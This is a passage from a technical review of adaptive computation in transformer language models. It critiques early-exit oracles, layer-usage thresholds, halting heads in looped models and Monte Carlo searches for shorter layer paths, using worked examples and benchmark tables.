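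A bigger problem is that the oracle isn't an upper bound on early exit, although Wei and colleagues treat it as one. Adding a constant to every logit can change the cosine similarity without changing the softmax probabilities. The logits (1, 0, −1) and (4, 3, 2) give identical probabilities, yet their similarity is only 0.26. The logits (5.1, 5, 0) and (5, 5.1, 0) have a similarity of 0.9998 but different top tokens. The oracle can therefore reject a layer that already predicts the right token and accept one that doesn't.

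An oracle that exits once the top token matches the full model's, like the one Schuster and colleagues used, would reproduce the full model's answer exactly here, because the whole model runs at every step and no keys or values are missing. It would also skip layers whenever the final token ranked first before the last layer. *Early Exit Is a Natural Capability in Transformer-based Models* (2024) reports that Llama-2 chat models have such exits without extra training, in a test that also ran the full model for every token. The figures in the table therefore show how rarely the intermediate logits as a whole resemble the final ones, which is a stricter condition than giving the same answer.

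The decline across generations is also less general than the paper's title suggests. Scores fall from 0.52 for Llama2-7B to 0.44 for Llama 3.3, but in the Qwen family they rise from 0.36 for Qwen2-7B to 0.41 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.51 for Qwen3-8B. GPT-OSS-20B, a recent model, has the highest score.

Within the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Llama 4 families, larger models mostly score higher, and Wei and colleagues attribute this to greater redundancy between layers. They also conclude that ordinary transformers suit early exit better than mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many MLPs, or state space models, which carry a running summary of the text instead of using attention. This comparison uses one model of each kind, and the top scorer, GPT-OSS-20B, is itself a mixture-of-experts model.

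The evidence on training is more consistent, and it suggests that more training makes the middle layers' states less like predictions. In checkpoints of Pythia-12B, the middle layers grew less similar to the final layer as training went on. Elhoushi and colleagues likewise found that ordinary pretraining raised the perplexity of early exits by orders of magnitude.

### What the early predictions are

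When the output head doesn't produce the model's final answer from an intermediate state, the state may lack the answer or hold it in a form the head can't decode. To separate these cases, Kaplan tested predictions from layer 12 of 24 in Qwen2.5-0.5B. A prediction passed if it was among the full model's most probable tokens, those that together hold 90% of the probability. With the output head alone, at most 1.4% of predictions passed. After Kaplan fitted a matrix to convert layer 12's states into a form the head can decode, 61% to 78% passed, depending on the kind of text. Much of the information was therefore present halfway through the model, but Wei and colleagues' readout would have missed it.

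Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, used similar fitted translations at every layer of GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. They gave the models Wikipedia passages cut off at random points and recorded each layer's top prediction. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the predictions were among the ten most frequent tokens in the corpus, such as "the" and "of", compared with only about a third of the final predictions.

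By the last layer, the model had changed about 80% of the first layer's predictions from the ten most frequent tokens and nearly all of its predictions of rare tokens. Gupta and colleagues explain the early preference for common tokens as a sensible fallback, since a model that has gathered little context does best to guess a common word. To check whether their fitted translations caused the pattern, they trained new ones that learned from the most frequent token a thousand times less often. That token still dominated the early layers' predictions.

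A correct early prediction is hard to interpret. If a layer predicts "the" regardless of the context, it will be right whenever the next word is "the". An oracle would let that token exit early, even though the model had not yet used the context to predict it.

The layer at which a token first becomes the model's top prediction varies a lot. In both Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, it is around layer 5 on average for determiners such as "the" and closer to layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. It also depends on the token's position within an answer. When Pythia-6.9B recalled a three-token fact, such as "New York City", the first token became the top prediction around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12, so the model needed fewer layers to predict "City" once it had written "New York".

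A token can reach the top rank and then lose it at a later layer, so these depths are too early to use as exit points. Gupta and colleagues also recorded the layer at which tokens reached the top rank for the last time, and the ordering was similar.

On multiple-choice questions, the models narrowed their top predictions to the valid options in roughly the first half of the network and chose between them in the second half. Gupta and colleagues found support for this with an intervention that doesn't depend on the fitted translations. They took a state from a sentiment question, whose options are "positive" and "negative", and inserted it at the same layer while the model answered an MMLU question. After an early insertion the model still answered with a letter from A to D, but after a late one it answered "positive" or "negative". A model stopped at the midpoint might therefore give a valid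 option without having chosen the right one.

### Different exits for different requests

If easy tokens can stop early, text with many easy tokens should allow more exits. Kaplan tested this on three instruction-tuned models with unchanged weights, using seven sets of sixty prompts. A fitted readout at half depth proposed each token, and the model ran its remaining layers only if the readout's confidence fell below a threshold. For each set, Kaplan chose the lowest threshold at which 90% of the early tokens were acceptable by the standard above. The table shows the share of tokens that could then exit, for six of the sets:

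| Kind of request | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems | 96.4% | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| Extracting facts from a text | 66.9% | 73.4% | 90.0% |
| Customer-service replies | 56.8% | 63.0% | 71.9% |
| Completing Python functions | 29.3% | 24.6% | 52.5% |
| Explanations in English | 21.8% | 8.5% | 24.1% |
| The same explanations in Chinese | 7.6% | 9.8% | 15.4% |

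Using one threshold strict enough for all seven sets lowers the smallest model's exit rate on arithmetic from 96% to 50%. Exit rates differ far more between arithmetic and English explanations than between English and Chinese, and in Qwen2.5-7B a slightly larger share of Chinese tokens than English tokens could exit early. The table therefore doesn't support Kaplan's conclusion that language matters more than any other factor tested.

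The arithmetic figures look like proof that these problems need only half the network. Kaplan then let the models write full solutions to sixty new problems and checked the answers:

| Model | All layers | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60 | 10 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60 | 12 | 34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60 | 28 | 40 |

Both thresholds are far stricter than the thresholds of 0.30 to 0.39 that had seemed safe for arithmetic. One model with early exits was asked for the mileage of a car that travels 75 miles on 5 gallons. It wrote a plausible opening and then "Miles: 1000", a number that appears nowhere in the problem.

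The token-level test missed this because perhaps five of the about 200 tokens in a solution determine the answer. If only those five are wrong, 97.5% of the tokens still pass. The test is also least strict for digits, where errors matter most, because several digits may be probable enough to count as acceptable. The model can stop at half depth for most tokens in a solution, but not for the few that determine the answer.

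Errors also build up as the model generates text. When Kaplan made every token of Qwen2.5-0.5B exit at layer 12, the text stayed coherent for about eight tokens. Refitting the readout on the model's own degraded text improved perplexity from 178 to 16, but the text still stayed coherent for only nine tokens. Running the full model on uncertain tokens gave a perplexity of 3.2, compared with 14.4 for running it at fixed intervals with the same amount of compute.

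### Why skipping a middle layer does less harm

An early exit always removes the end of the network, and *AdaSkip* (2025) notes that important layers may lie there. Take the six-layer model again and allow each token four layers. Exiting after layer 4 gives the output head

$$h_1 + u_1 + u_2 + u_3 + u_4,$$

while skipping layers 3 and 4 gives it

$$h_1 + u_1 + u_2 + u_5' + u_6'.$$

Both sums lack two updates, but in the second, layers 5 and 6 still run. They can convert the state into the form the output head reads, and perhaps partly make up for the missing updates. After an exit, no layers remain to do either. The conversion matters, since deleting only the last layer of Llama-2-7B nearly doubled its perplexity.

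In *Dynamic layer selection in decoder-only transformers*, Glavas, Chataoui and colleagues (2024) compared layer skipping and early exit on OPT-1.3B, a 24-layer model from Meta that they had fine-tuned to follow instructions. For each number of layers, they measured how closely the states matched those of the full model. Skipping layers at even intervals preserved the final state best, and early exit preserved it worst. Early exit did better on the intermediate states, because every layer before the exit receives its normal input. At 12 or 16 layers, evenly spaced skipping matched early exit on the intermediate states and came much closer to the full model's final state.

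Early exit mostly harms the current prediction and leaves accurate keys and values in the layers that ran. Skipping layers harms the prediction less but introduces small errors into the keys and values of every later layer. Glavas and colleagues tested only one small, older model, and they compared its hidden states rather than its answers. They also compared the exit state with the final state directly, without a fitted translation like Kaplan's, so some of early exit's disadvantage may come from the form of the state rather than from missing computation.

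## How much of a usage figure comes from the threshold?

Every halting rule compares its signal with a chosen threshold. Kaplan could change the share of tokens that exit early by changing the threshold, and the layer usage that Shemiranifar reports also depends on one. The finding that Qwen uses 30% of its layers depends on the L2 rule and α = 0.8 as well as on the model, so a different α gives a different percentage for the same activations.

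### One token, five possible answers

For the token in the earlier six-layer example, the L2 rule counted two layers as used at α = 0.8. Here is the same token at α = 0.2 and α = 1.0, where the spread is the largest progress so far minus the smallest:

| Layer | Progress | Spread | Threshold at α = 0.2 | Result | Threshold at α = 1.0 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | Used | 0 | Used |
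| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.6 | Used | 3 | Unused |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.7 | Unused | 3.5 | Unused |
| 4 | −0.3 | 4.3 | 0.86 | Unused | 4.3 | Unused |
| 5 | 1.8 | 4.3 | 0.86 | Used | 4.3 | Unused |
| 6 | 8 | 8.3 | 1.66 | Used | 8.3 | Unused |

At α = 0.2, a layer's progress has to reach only a fifth of the spread. Layer 2 passes because its progress of 1 is above 0.6, and layer 5 passes because its progress of 1.8 is above 0.86. Layer 3 narrowly fails, and layer 4 fails because it shortens the vector. Four of the six layers count as used.

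At α = 1.0, a layer counts as used only if its progress is at least as large as the whole spread. Layer 6 makes the most progress, 8, but the spread is 8.3 because layer 4 shortened the vector by 0.3. Only layer 1 counts as used, because its threshold is zero.

Dividing each layer's progress by the spread gives the highest α at which the layer still counts. This is 0.33 for layer 2, 0.14 for layer 3, 0.42 for layer 5 and 0.96 for layer 6. Layer 1 always counts and layer 4 never does. As α rises from just above 0 to 1, the usage for this one token falls from 83% to 67%, 50%, 33% and then 17%. It stays at 33% for α between 0.42 and 0.96. If a real model's usage figure stayed constant over a range that wide, it would depend much less on the researcher's choice of α.

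At α = 1.0, once any layer has shortened a token's vector, no later layer can count as used, because its progress would have to exceed a maximum that includes its own progress. If the program then skips every layer marked unused, no further layers run on that token, which amounts to an early exit.

### The sweep on BoolQ

Shemiranifar varied α from 0.1 to 1.0 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, for all three instruction-tuned models. Usage fell as α rose. Accuracy generally fell too for Llama and Mistral, but for Qwen it generally rose and peaked at α = 1.0. At that setting, Qwen used about 20% of its layers, or between five and six of 28 per token.

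The scores at α = 0.8 put that peak in context:

| Model | Score with all layers | Score at α = 0.8 | Usage, prompt | Usage, response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 76.38 | 75.92 | 64% | 72% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 84.98 | 83.18 | 71% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 86.40 | 83.81 | 36% | 36% |

All three models lose accuracy here, and Qwen loses the most. Of the settings that skip layers, α = 1.0 gives Qwen its best result, but Shemiranifar doesn't claim that this result beats the full model.

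It is still hard to explain why Qwen's accuracy rises with α. Accuracy should stay flat if the layers marked unused are idle, and fall, as it does for Llama and Mistral, if they do useful work. For fixed activations, a lower α keeps every layer that a higher α keeps and adds others, so Qwen's answers seem to get worse when it runs more layers. Perhaps some layers lower accuracy when they run on a state that lacks other layers' updates, so skipping them too helps. But at α = 1.0 many tokens may in effect be exiting after a few layers, and early exits from unmodified models usually give poor answers. This is another reason to check that the mask removes the layers it marks.

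Lowering α toward zero doesn't recover the full model, because the rule still skips every layer that shortens the vector. A sweep over α should therefore include a separate run without any skipping.

The same α can be strict for one model and lenient for another, because the threshold depends on how each model's vectors grow. The table therefore doesn't show that Qwen needs half as many layers as Mistral. A fairer comparison of usage would set α separately for each model, for example at the highest value where the model loses no more than one point.

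### The choice of signal matters as much

Wei and colleagues ran a similar sweep with their early-exit oracle, using Qwen3-8B on GSM8K. They compared each layer with the last one by the cosine similarity of their states, the cosine similarity of their logits, and the overlap between their ten most probable tokens.

Only logit similarity produced a trade-off between accuracy and skipped layers. At low thresholds the model skipped many layers and lost most of its accuracy, and at high thresholds it kept its accuracy but skipped few layers. With the other two signals, the model stayed accurate at every threshold tested but skipped hardly any layers. A researcher who used state similarity would conclude that Qwen3-8B needs nearly all its layers, while one who used logit similarity could report almost any figure, depending on the threshold.

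Wei and colleagues take the flat curves to mean that states and candidate tokens settle late, and they prefer logit similarity because it responds most to the threshold. That makes it a convenient control but not a better test of whether the model has finished computing the answer. The thresholds also aren't comparable between signals. If a layer's logits have a similarity of 0.9 to the final ones and its state has a similarity of 0.6, a threshold of 0.8 allows an exit under logit similarity but not under state similarity.

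### Four criteria on one model

Hu and colleagues used three criteria to locate the depth at which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct turns from building features to refining its output. Two of these use the logit lens. One tracks the KL divergence, which measures how far the intermediate probabilities are from the final ones, and the other tracks how many of the five most probable tokens match.

| Criterion | Cut-off | Result |
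|---|---|---|
| L2 rule | Progress of at least 80% of the spread | 29% to 36% of layers used |
| Cosine similarity of update and state | Average turns from negative to positive | Transition at 64% to 75% of depth |
| Logit-lens divergence | Falls below half its maximum | Transition at 93% of depth |
| Top-five overlap | First exceeds 0.3 | Transition at 96% of depth |

The four figures measure different things, since the L2 figure is a share of layers and the other three are positions in the stack. A ten-layer model that uses only layers 1, 9 and 10 has a usage of 30%, although its last used layer is at 100% of its depth. Similarly, after a transition at 64%, the remaining 36% of the layers may still be refining the prediction. So 30% and 93% don't contradict each other, and neither gives the share of layers the model could do without. The L2 figure also comes from different tests (MMLU,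 GPQA Diamond and BoolQ) than the others (HellaSwag, GSM8K and AIME24).

The three positions differ partly because of their cut-offs. Zero is a natural boundary for the cosine criterion because it separates updates that point against the state from updates that point along it. The other two cut-offs, half the maximum divergence and an overlap of 0.3, are conventions, and stricter values would move the transition later.

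A cut-off based on a maximum can also make a measurement unstable. Suppose the divergence after each of six layers is 8, 7, 7, 6, 3 and 0. Half the maximum is 4, so the transition is at layer 5. If only the first value changed, from 8 to 15, half the maximum would be 7.5 and the transition would move to layer 2. A similar effect may explain a strange result from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained to write long chains of reasoning. By the divergence criterion, its transition is at 7% of its depth on GSM8K but at 75% on HellaSwag and 89% on AIME24. By top-five overlap, it is at 86% to 89% on all three. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures, especially the two based on the logit lens, are somewhat unstable.

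### Does a threshold carry over to other inputs?

A threshold would be a more useful measure if it meant the same thing for every input. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) tested whether it does on Laya, a 28-layer encoder with 421 million parameters. Laya reads a text, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option in one pass. Khan and Tiwari let it stop once its top option reached a threshold probability. They chose the threshold that ran the fewest layers while changing at most 1% of Laya's decisions on synthetic items of the kinds it was trained on. They then applied that threshold unchanged to items in a new format and to 800 questions from public benchmarks.

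| Where Laya could stop | Threshold | Layers run, familiar items | Layers run, new format | Layers run, public questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After any layer from 14 to 27 | 0.55 | 22.8 | 24.5 | 27.0 |
| After layer 20 only | 0.36 | 23.0 | 28.0 | 28.0 |
| After layer 20 only, confidence rescaled | 0.50 | 20.4 | 21.3 | 26.3 |

With the same weights and threshold, usage in the first row rises from 81% on familiar items to 96% on public questions. The public questions may be harder for Laya, which gets only 37% of them right. But deleting the last six layers changed only 9.1% of its decisions on them, so 22 layers would usually have given the same decision as all 28. The rule ran the extra layers because Laya's confidence was lower. At layer 20, the average top probability was 36% on familiar items, right at the threshold for that exit, and 27% on public questions.

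In the last row, Khan and Tiwari divided the scores at the exit by a fitted constant, called a temperature, before computing the probabilities. This doesn't change which option ranks first, but it changes how confident Laya appears on one item compared with another. Choosing the threshold again on the rescaled probabilities reduced the average on familiar items from 23.0 to 20.4 layers, though the network and its intermediate decisions stayed the same. When Laya could stop after any layer from 14 to 27, however, rescaling raised the average from 22.8 to 26.4.

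On unfamiliar items, Laya's threshold ran more layers than necessary but changed none of the decisions. In *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?*, Pagadala (2026) found a rule that stopped too early. It was tested on Ouro-1.4B, a looped language model that applies the same block of layers up to four times. Pagadala trained a small probe to predict when the model's choice of answer would no longer change, and allowed an accuracy loss of one percentage point. On Social IQa, a benchmark left out of development, the probe stopped early on most questions and accuracy fell by 3.26 points. Ouro's own exit gate, which was trained with the model to decide when to stop, stayed within the limit.

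Language models with ordinary layers show the same dependence on the task. In the oracle experiments of Wei and colleagues, the threshold that skipped the most layers while losing no more than five points was 0.95 for Qwen3-8B on MMLU and 0.86 on GSM8K. For Llama2-7B, the threshold was lower on MMLU, at 0.70, than on GSM8K, at 0.80. At 0.86, Qwen3-8B would probably have lost more than five points on MMLU, since otherwise the search should have chosen that threshold there too.

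There is also evidence that usage at a fixed threshold can be stable across different kinds of text. *Depth-Adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) reports where tokens stopped in two looped models, Ouro-1.4B and Huginn, on short instructions, chat requests and long scientific articles. At any given threshold, the share of tokens stopping at each depth was similar for all three, but changing the threshold shifted it considerably.

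However, they replayed reference responses of fixed length and didn't score answers on these three sets. A threshold can produce the same usage on two kinds of text but reduce accuracy more on one of them. The accuracy figures come from a separate test on GSM8K, where Ouro performed well down to an average of about 2.5 loops and Huginn down to about 8 of 16.

In the GSM8K test, Ouro's tokens stopped at three of its four possible depths, and Huginn's at four to seven of sixteen. Schwethelm and colleagues had ruled out stopping after one loop, so three was the most depths Ouro's tokens could use. Raising the threshold also has opposite effects in the two models. Ouro stops when an accumulated exit probability reaches the threshold, so raising it makes tokens run longer. Huginn stops when its state changes by less than the threshold from one loop to the next, so raising it makes tokens stop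 sooner.

### Predicted depth and actual depth

In looped models, too, the average number of loops predicted can be far from the number the model runs. *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (Wu, Heo and Tan, 2026) trained models with up to eight loops and a halting head, a small component that gives the probability of stopping after each loop. The head's predicted number of loops is the average over these probabilities. At inference, the standard rule stops processing a token once the probabilities add up to a threshold such as 90%.

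Suppose the head puts 88% of the probability on loop 1 and 12% on loop 8. The predicted average is 0.88 × 1 + 0.12 × 8, or 1.84 loops. The token stops after one loop if the threshold is 85%, but goes through all eight if the threshold is 90%, because the running total of the probability stays at 88% until the last loop.

Many of the trained heads behaved similarly. When Wu and colleagues trained the model to predict from a weighted mixture of the states after all loops, the heads predicted 3.6 to 3.8 loops, but tokens ran 7.6 to 7.9 under the 90% rule. Lowering the threshold made tokens stop earlier, but once they stopped more than about one loop early, the model did worse than a model that ran the same number of loops without a halting head. A token that stops early is predicted from the state at the loop where it stops, and training had never scored any loop's state on its own.

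Models did stop early when training scored every loop and strongly penalized late stopping. The results below are for one such model, limited to 16 loops, at several thresholds. Loss is in bits per byte of text, and lower is better.

| Stops once probabilities reach | Average loops run | Share of the 16 loops | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.0 | 100% | 1.213 |
| 70% | 6.5 | 41% | 1.213 |
| 50% | 4.8 | 30% | 1.214 |
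| 30% | 3.6 | 22% | 1.217 |
| 10% | 2.4 | 15% | 1.229 |
| 5% | 2.1 | 13% | 1.238 |

Changing the threshold can set this model's usage anywhere from 13% to 100%, but the loss column lets us interpret those figures. Running the same weights on different hardware can change the loss by up to 0.0045, so the model performs about equally well in the first four rows. Quality starts to fall below about 3.6 loops.

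Even this curve should be compared with results from other models. A model trained to run exactly six loops reached 1.207, better than the adaptive model's score with all sixteen. The adaptive model loses little by stopping early partly because its later loops added almost nothing. If the score holds when usage is low, that can mean the full run was wasteful for that model, rather than that the task needs so little computation.

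A server usually processes tokens from many requests together, and the whole batch continues until its last token stops, so the hardware can run more loops than the average token uses. In a 370-million-parameter model, the head predicted 4.1 loops, tokens stopped after 2.8 on average, and a batch of 32 ran 4.4. A paper could report any of these three figures as the model's average depth. Pagadala notes that Ouro's released code runs all four loops and then selects which loop's output to read, so its exits save no computation.

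### How to report usage

A usage figure should come with its rule and threshold, and with accuracy and usage measured across the whole range of thresholds. The resulting curve shows whether the chosen threshold lies on a plateau or just before a sharp drop in accuracy. For looped models, Wu and colleagues also recommend reporting the number of loops predicted, the number that tokens actually run, and the number that a batch runs.

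Researchers should choose the threshold on one set of questions and measure accuracy on another. BoolQ's usual evaluation set has 3,270 questions, so a score near 84% has a standard error of about 0.6 points. If ten values of α were equally good and their errors were independent, the best of the ten would score about one point above their average by chance. Runs on the same questions share much of their error, so the real bias would be smaller, but many claimed gains from skipping are also small.

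The rule for choosing the threshold can affect which method looks better. Pagadala compared the trained probe with Ouro's own gate on 8,517 questions not used in development. One rule chose the threshold that saved the most loops while lowering accuracy on the development questions by at most one point. Under this rule, the gate saved more than the probe, by 2.2% of the four-loop budget. A stricter rule also required the upper end of the estimated range for the accuracy loss to stay within one point. Under that rule, the probe saved more, by 5.3%. The simpler rule's thresholds met the one-point limit on the development questions, but the methods exceeded it on most of the new tests.

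A curve should also be compared with one from random skipping at the same usage. Wu and colleagues ran a control of this kind on a 140-million-parameter model. They kept the halting rule's loop counts but assigned them to tokens at random, which meant an easy token could get the eight loops meant for a hard one. The loss rose from 1.220 to 1.229, so choosing the right tokens accounted for about two-fifths of the model's lead over one without a halting head. The rest came from the model's tolerance for running few loops on any token.

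At every α, the BoolQ sweep would need the random control suggested earlier, which keeps each token's number of layers unchanged. A second control could swap those numbers between tokens. If Qwen's accuracy still rose with α under both controls, the rise would not depend on which layers the L2 rule marks as unused.

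## How few layers are enough when they are chosen for each input?

An experimenter can also try many combinations of layers on one question and see which give the right answer. This is more direct than a halting rule and needs no threshold, but it is an oracle method because the experimenter has to know the answer in advance.

### Searching for a path through the layers

A 32-layer model has about 4.3 billion possible subsets of layers, so nobody can try them all. Li, Li and Zhou (2025), in *Skip a Layer or Loop it?*, explored them with Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from game-playing programs. The search starts from the normal path through all the layers and edits it. An edit either skips a block of one to four consecutive layers or repeats such a block up to four times. Each round has four steps:

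1. Select a promising path from those already in the tree.
2. Add one edit to it.
3. Run the model on the question along the new path, and give a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. Credit the reward to the new path and to every path it grew from.

The score that guides the first step is

$$\text{UCB}(P) = \frac{Q(P)}{v(P)} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln V}{v(P)}} - \lambda\frac{|P|}{N}.$$

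$Q(P)$ is the total reward credited to path $P$, $v(P)$ is the number of times the search has visited it, and $V$ is the number of rounds so far. The first term favours paths that have led to right answers, and the second favours paths the search has rarely tried. The third penalises longer paths, where $|P|$ is the number of layers the path runs and $N$ is the number of layers the model has.

Li and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 5, so skipping seven layers of a 32-layer model raises a path's score by 1.09. That is more than the difference in score between a path that is always right and one that is always wrong, so the search strongly favours short paths. The search ran for 200 rounds on each question, with 500 questions from each of seven test sets.

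### What the search found

Two of the test sets, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, contain multiple-choice science questions from school exams. The other five are levels of DART-Math, a collection of maths problems with open answers. The table shows accuracy in percent for the instruction-tuned models, first with the normal path and then with the best path found using skips alone:

| Model | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | Easiest maths | Hardest maths |
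|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B-Instruct | 39.8 → 86.8 | 37.4 → 86.6 | 13.0 → 30.2 | 14.4 → 13.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 76.0 → 92.8 | 69.0 → 93.2 | 10.0 → 44.2 | 12.4 → 13.4 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B-Instruct | 53.2 → 89.4 | 41.6 → 85.4 | 14.8 → 29.8 | 0.6 → 5.6 |

Some of these figures are odd. The 8B model does worse on the easiest maths than on the hardest, so something other than difficulty, perhaps the format of its answers, may be lowering its score. The 3B model loses accuracy on the hardest maths, although a search that starts from the normal path should never do worse than that path.

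When the search could also repeat layers, it found a shorter path for more than 75% of the questions that the models already answered correctly. This is a modest result, because a path counts as shorter even if it saves only one layer, and removing one middle layer usually doesn't change the prediction. *Dr.LLM* (Heakl, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) used a similar search to produce training data, and the paths it kept saved 1.82 layers on average.

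The shortest 5% of the successful paths Li and colleagues found still used 20 to 22 layers in the 3B models and 22.5 to 25 in the 8B models, at most about 30% fewer than the full model. Shemiranifar's rule skips about 70% of Qwen's layers without access to the correct answer. Shorter paths may exist for Llama too, since 200 rounds of search cover very few of the possible paths and each edit removes at most four layers.

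The paths almost always kept the earliest layers. Skip rates rose through the middle of the network and fell again towards the end, most sharply in the small models without instruction tuning. Similarly, removing the same layer for every input did the least harm when that layer was in the middle.

### How a search can succeed by luck

Suppose a model knows nothing about a question with four options, and each path through its layers amounts to an independent random guess. One path is right 25% of the time. The chance that at least one of ten paths is right is

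$$1 - 0.75^{10} = 94\%.$$

Suppose a search tries ten paths through a model's layers, and one gives the correct answer by luck. If the search checks each path against the known answer, it would keep that one, and the question would be counted as solvable with those layers. But the model has no way of selecting that path over the other nine, so the correct answer would be due to the search.

Most real paths share most of their layers and often give the same answer, so they aren't independent. But a search with 200 rounds can still find many correct answers by chance without much independence between paths. Llama-3-8B-Instruct missed 24% of the ARC-Easy questions, and skipping layers corrected 70% of those misses. Four random guesses per missed question would have corrected 68%.

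The results of the full search also look more like luck than knowledge. With skips and repeats together, all six models reached 95.8% on ARC-Easy. On ARC-Challenge, the four Llama models all reached 98.2%, and the two OLMoE models reached 97.4% and 98.0%. Before the search, one of the Llama models had scored 27.8% on ARC-Easy and 20.8% on ARC-Challenge, about what guessing would give. If the paths brought out each model's knowledge, the stronger models should have ended higher, and the top scores should have been lower on ARC-Challenge, the harder test. A limit shared by all six models probably comes from the questions or the scoring. For example, the scoring program may have marked every answer wrong on the remaining 21 of the 500 ARC-Easy questions.

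Luck could also explain which layers are skipped. A model usually produces nonsense without its first layer, and nonsense matches none of the answer options. If it skips a few middle layers, it still gives a valid answer, though sometimes a different one. A search that succeeded by luck would therefore also keep the early layers and skip the middle ones.

A search that tries many paths can find the right answer by chance, even on maths problems with open answers. If each path had a 1% chance of hitting the right number, at least one of ten independent paths would succeed about 10% of the time, and at least one of 200 would succeed about 87% of the time. Defenders of the search can argue that open answers are still much harder to hit by chance than multiple-choice ones. The table supports them to some extent, because skipping gained far less on the hardest maths than on multiple choice.

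*Skip a Layer or Loop It?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026), a follow-up with a nearly identical title, required models to give only the final answer, without any working. Such an answer is often a small whole number, which is easier to guess by chance. With layer skipping alone, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 42.3% to 67.1% on the easiest problems and from 8.6% to 18.7% on the hardest, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained only 7.6 and 4.4 percentage points.

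### Testing a path a second time

A path that gives the right answer for a good reason should still do so when an irrelevant detail of the question changes. For multiple-choice questions, the experimenter can test this by shuffling the options after the search and rerunning the same path. A path that only pushes the model towards option B will usually fail when the right answer moves to C.

In *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-time Versatility of LLMs*, Štefánik, Kadlčík and colleagues (2026) applied this control to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on ARC-AGI, a set of coloured-grid puzzles unrelated to the science questions. They turned each puzzle into a question with four options. The model missed 181 puzzles, and the search appeared to fix 82 of them. That number fell to 38 when the path also had to give the right answer under three new orderings of the options.

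More than half of the apparent repairs were therefore unreliable, but luck doesn't explain the rest. Of the 333 paths the search accepted, 119 (36%) passed all three orderings. A random guesser would pass 1.6% of the time, and paths the search rejected passed at about that rate. So better paths exist for some questions. But the verified repairs all repeated a block of layers rather than only skipping layers, so they don't support the idea that the model would do better with fewer layers.

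Running a path again with new random sampling is a weaker test, because it accounts for luck in the sampling but not for the luck of having tried many paths. Štefánik and colleagues did this with the instruction-tuned OLMo-3-7B on MMLU, choosing for each question among the normal path and ten others. The normal path scored 60.1%, the best choice in hindsight 82.7%, and a choice that had to be right in two separate samples 78.4%. A path with a consistent but mistaken bias on a question will give the same answer twice, and that answer is sometimes correct by chance.

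Open answers need a different control. The experimenter could test each path on reworded versions of the problem, or on the same problem with new numbers, and could give the full model as many sampled attempts as the search gets. Li and colleagues (2026) matched the number of attempts, but they tested a trained path predictor rather than the search itself. When one correct answer in five attempts was enough, sampling from the full Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct model raised its score from 32.8% to 43.8%, while five predicted paths raised it to 51.2%. More attempts would account for about 11 of the 18 points gained with predicted paths.

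Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, repeated the search on six models with their own code. They confirmed that most questions have a shorter path that gives the right answer, but found that paths for multiple-choice questions often fit the answer's position instead of its content. They also found that when a path corrects an error, undoing a single edit usually brings the error back. Paths that are right by luck would be this fragile, but so would a real repair that needs several edits at once.

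### An oracle with four models to choose from

Glavas and colleagues matched the average score of their 24-layer OPT model with an average of 5.6 layers (23.3%) by using an oracle to choose among responses from the full model and three shorter versions, which ran 4, 8 or 12 evenly spaced layers. All four versions answered the same 7,800 instructions, and the oracle picked one response to each instruction to get the highest average score within a limit on the average number of layers. It picked the 4-layer version's response for about 70% of the instructions.

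That figure leaves out the prompt, which always went through all 24 layers. The score, ROUGE-L, also depends heavily on chance, because it measures how closely a response's wording follows a single reference answer. Two equally good responses can score quite differently, so the best of four scores will beat the average even if the four versions are equally good. When the limit allowed all 24 layers for every instruction, the oracle still chose a shortened version more than 68% of the time. Yet the 4-layer version averaged only 0.249, against 0.342 for the full model. It seems unlikely that the full model was really the worse choice for two instructions in three.

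Glavas and colleagues recognised this problem and tried to measure it with a second oracle, which picked the best response from the versions within a fixed layer limit but couldn't use fewer layers on one instruction to allow more on another. At a limit of eight layers, the original oracle did much better, which they attribute to using layers where they are needed. But the second oracle could choose between only two responses at that limit, while the original could choose among all four, so part of the difference comes from the original having more chances to get a good response by luck. A cleaner test would choose the version using one sampled response, then score a fresh response from the same version.

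They also trained small controllers to decide from each token's state whether to skip a layer. For comparison, they trained identical controllers that always received the same vector as input, which could therefore learn how often to skip each layer but not when. Both kinds performed equally well, so the token's state added nothing measurable beyond learning which layers could be skipped on average. Larger controllers might do better, since each one here was a single linear map.

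### What trained routers achieve

Unlike a search, a router has to choose a path without using the correct answer, so its accuracy on new questions is a fairer measure of what choosing layers for each input can achieve.

Heakl and colleagues trained a router for each layer on 4,000 searched paths. On new questions of the same kinds, accuracy rose by an average of 2.25 points across six models, with 5 fewer layer runs per example. That saving is small, since they count runs over the whole response and a 32-layer model makes 320 runs to write ten tokens. On eight other benchmarks, accuracy fell by 0.85 points. The predictor that Li and colleagues trained in 2026 also saved little. In a 24-layer Qwen model, its paths averaged 23.3 layers on the easiest maths and 23.8 on the hardest.

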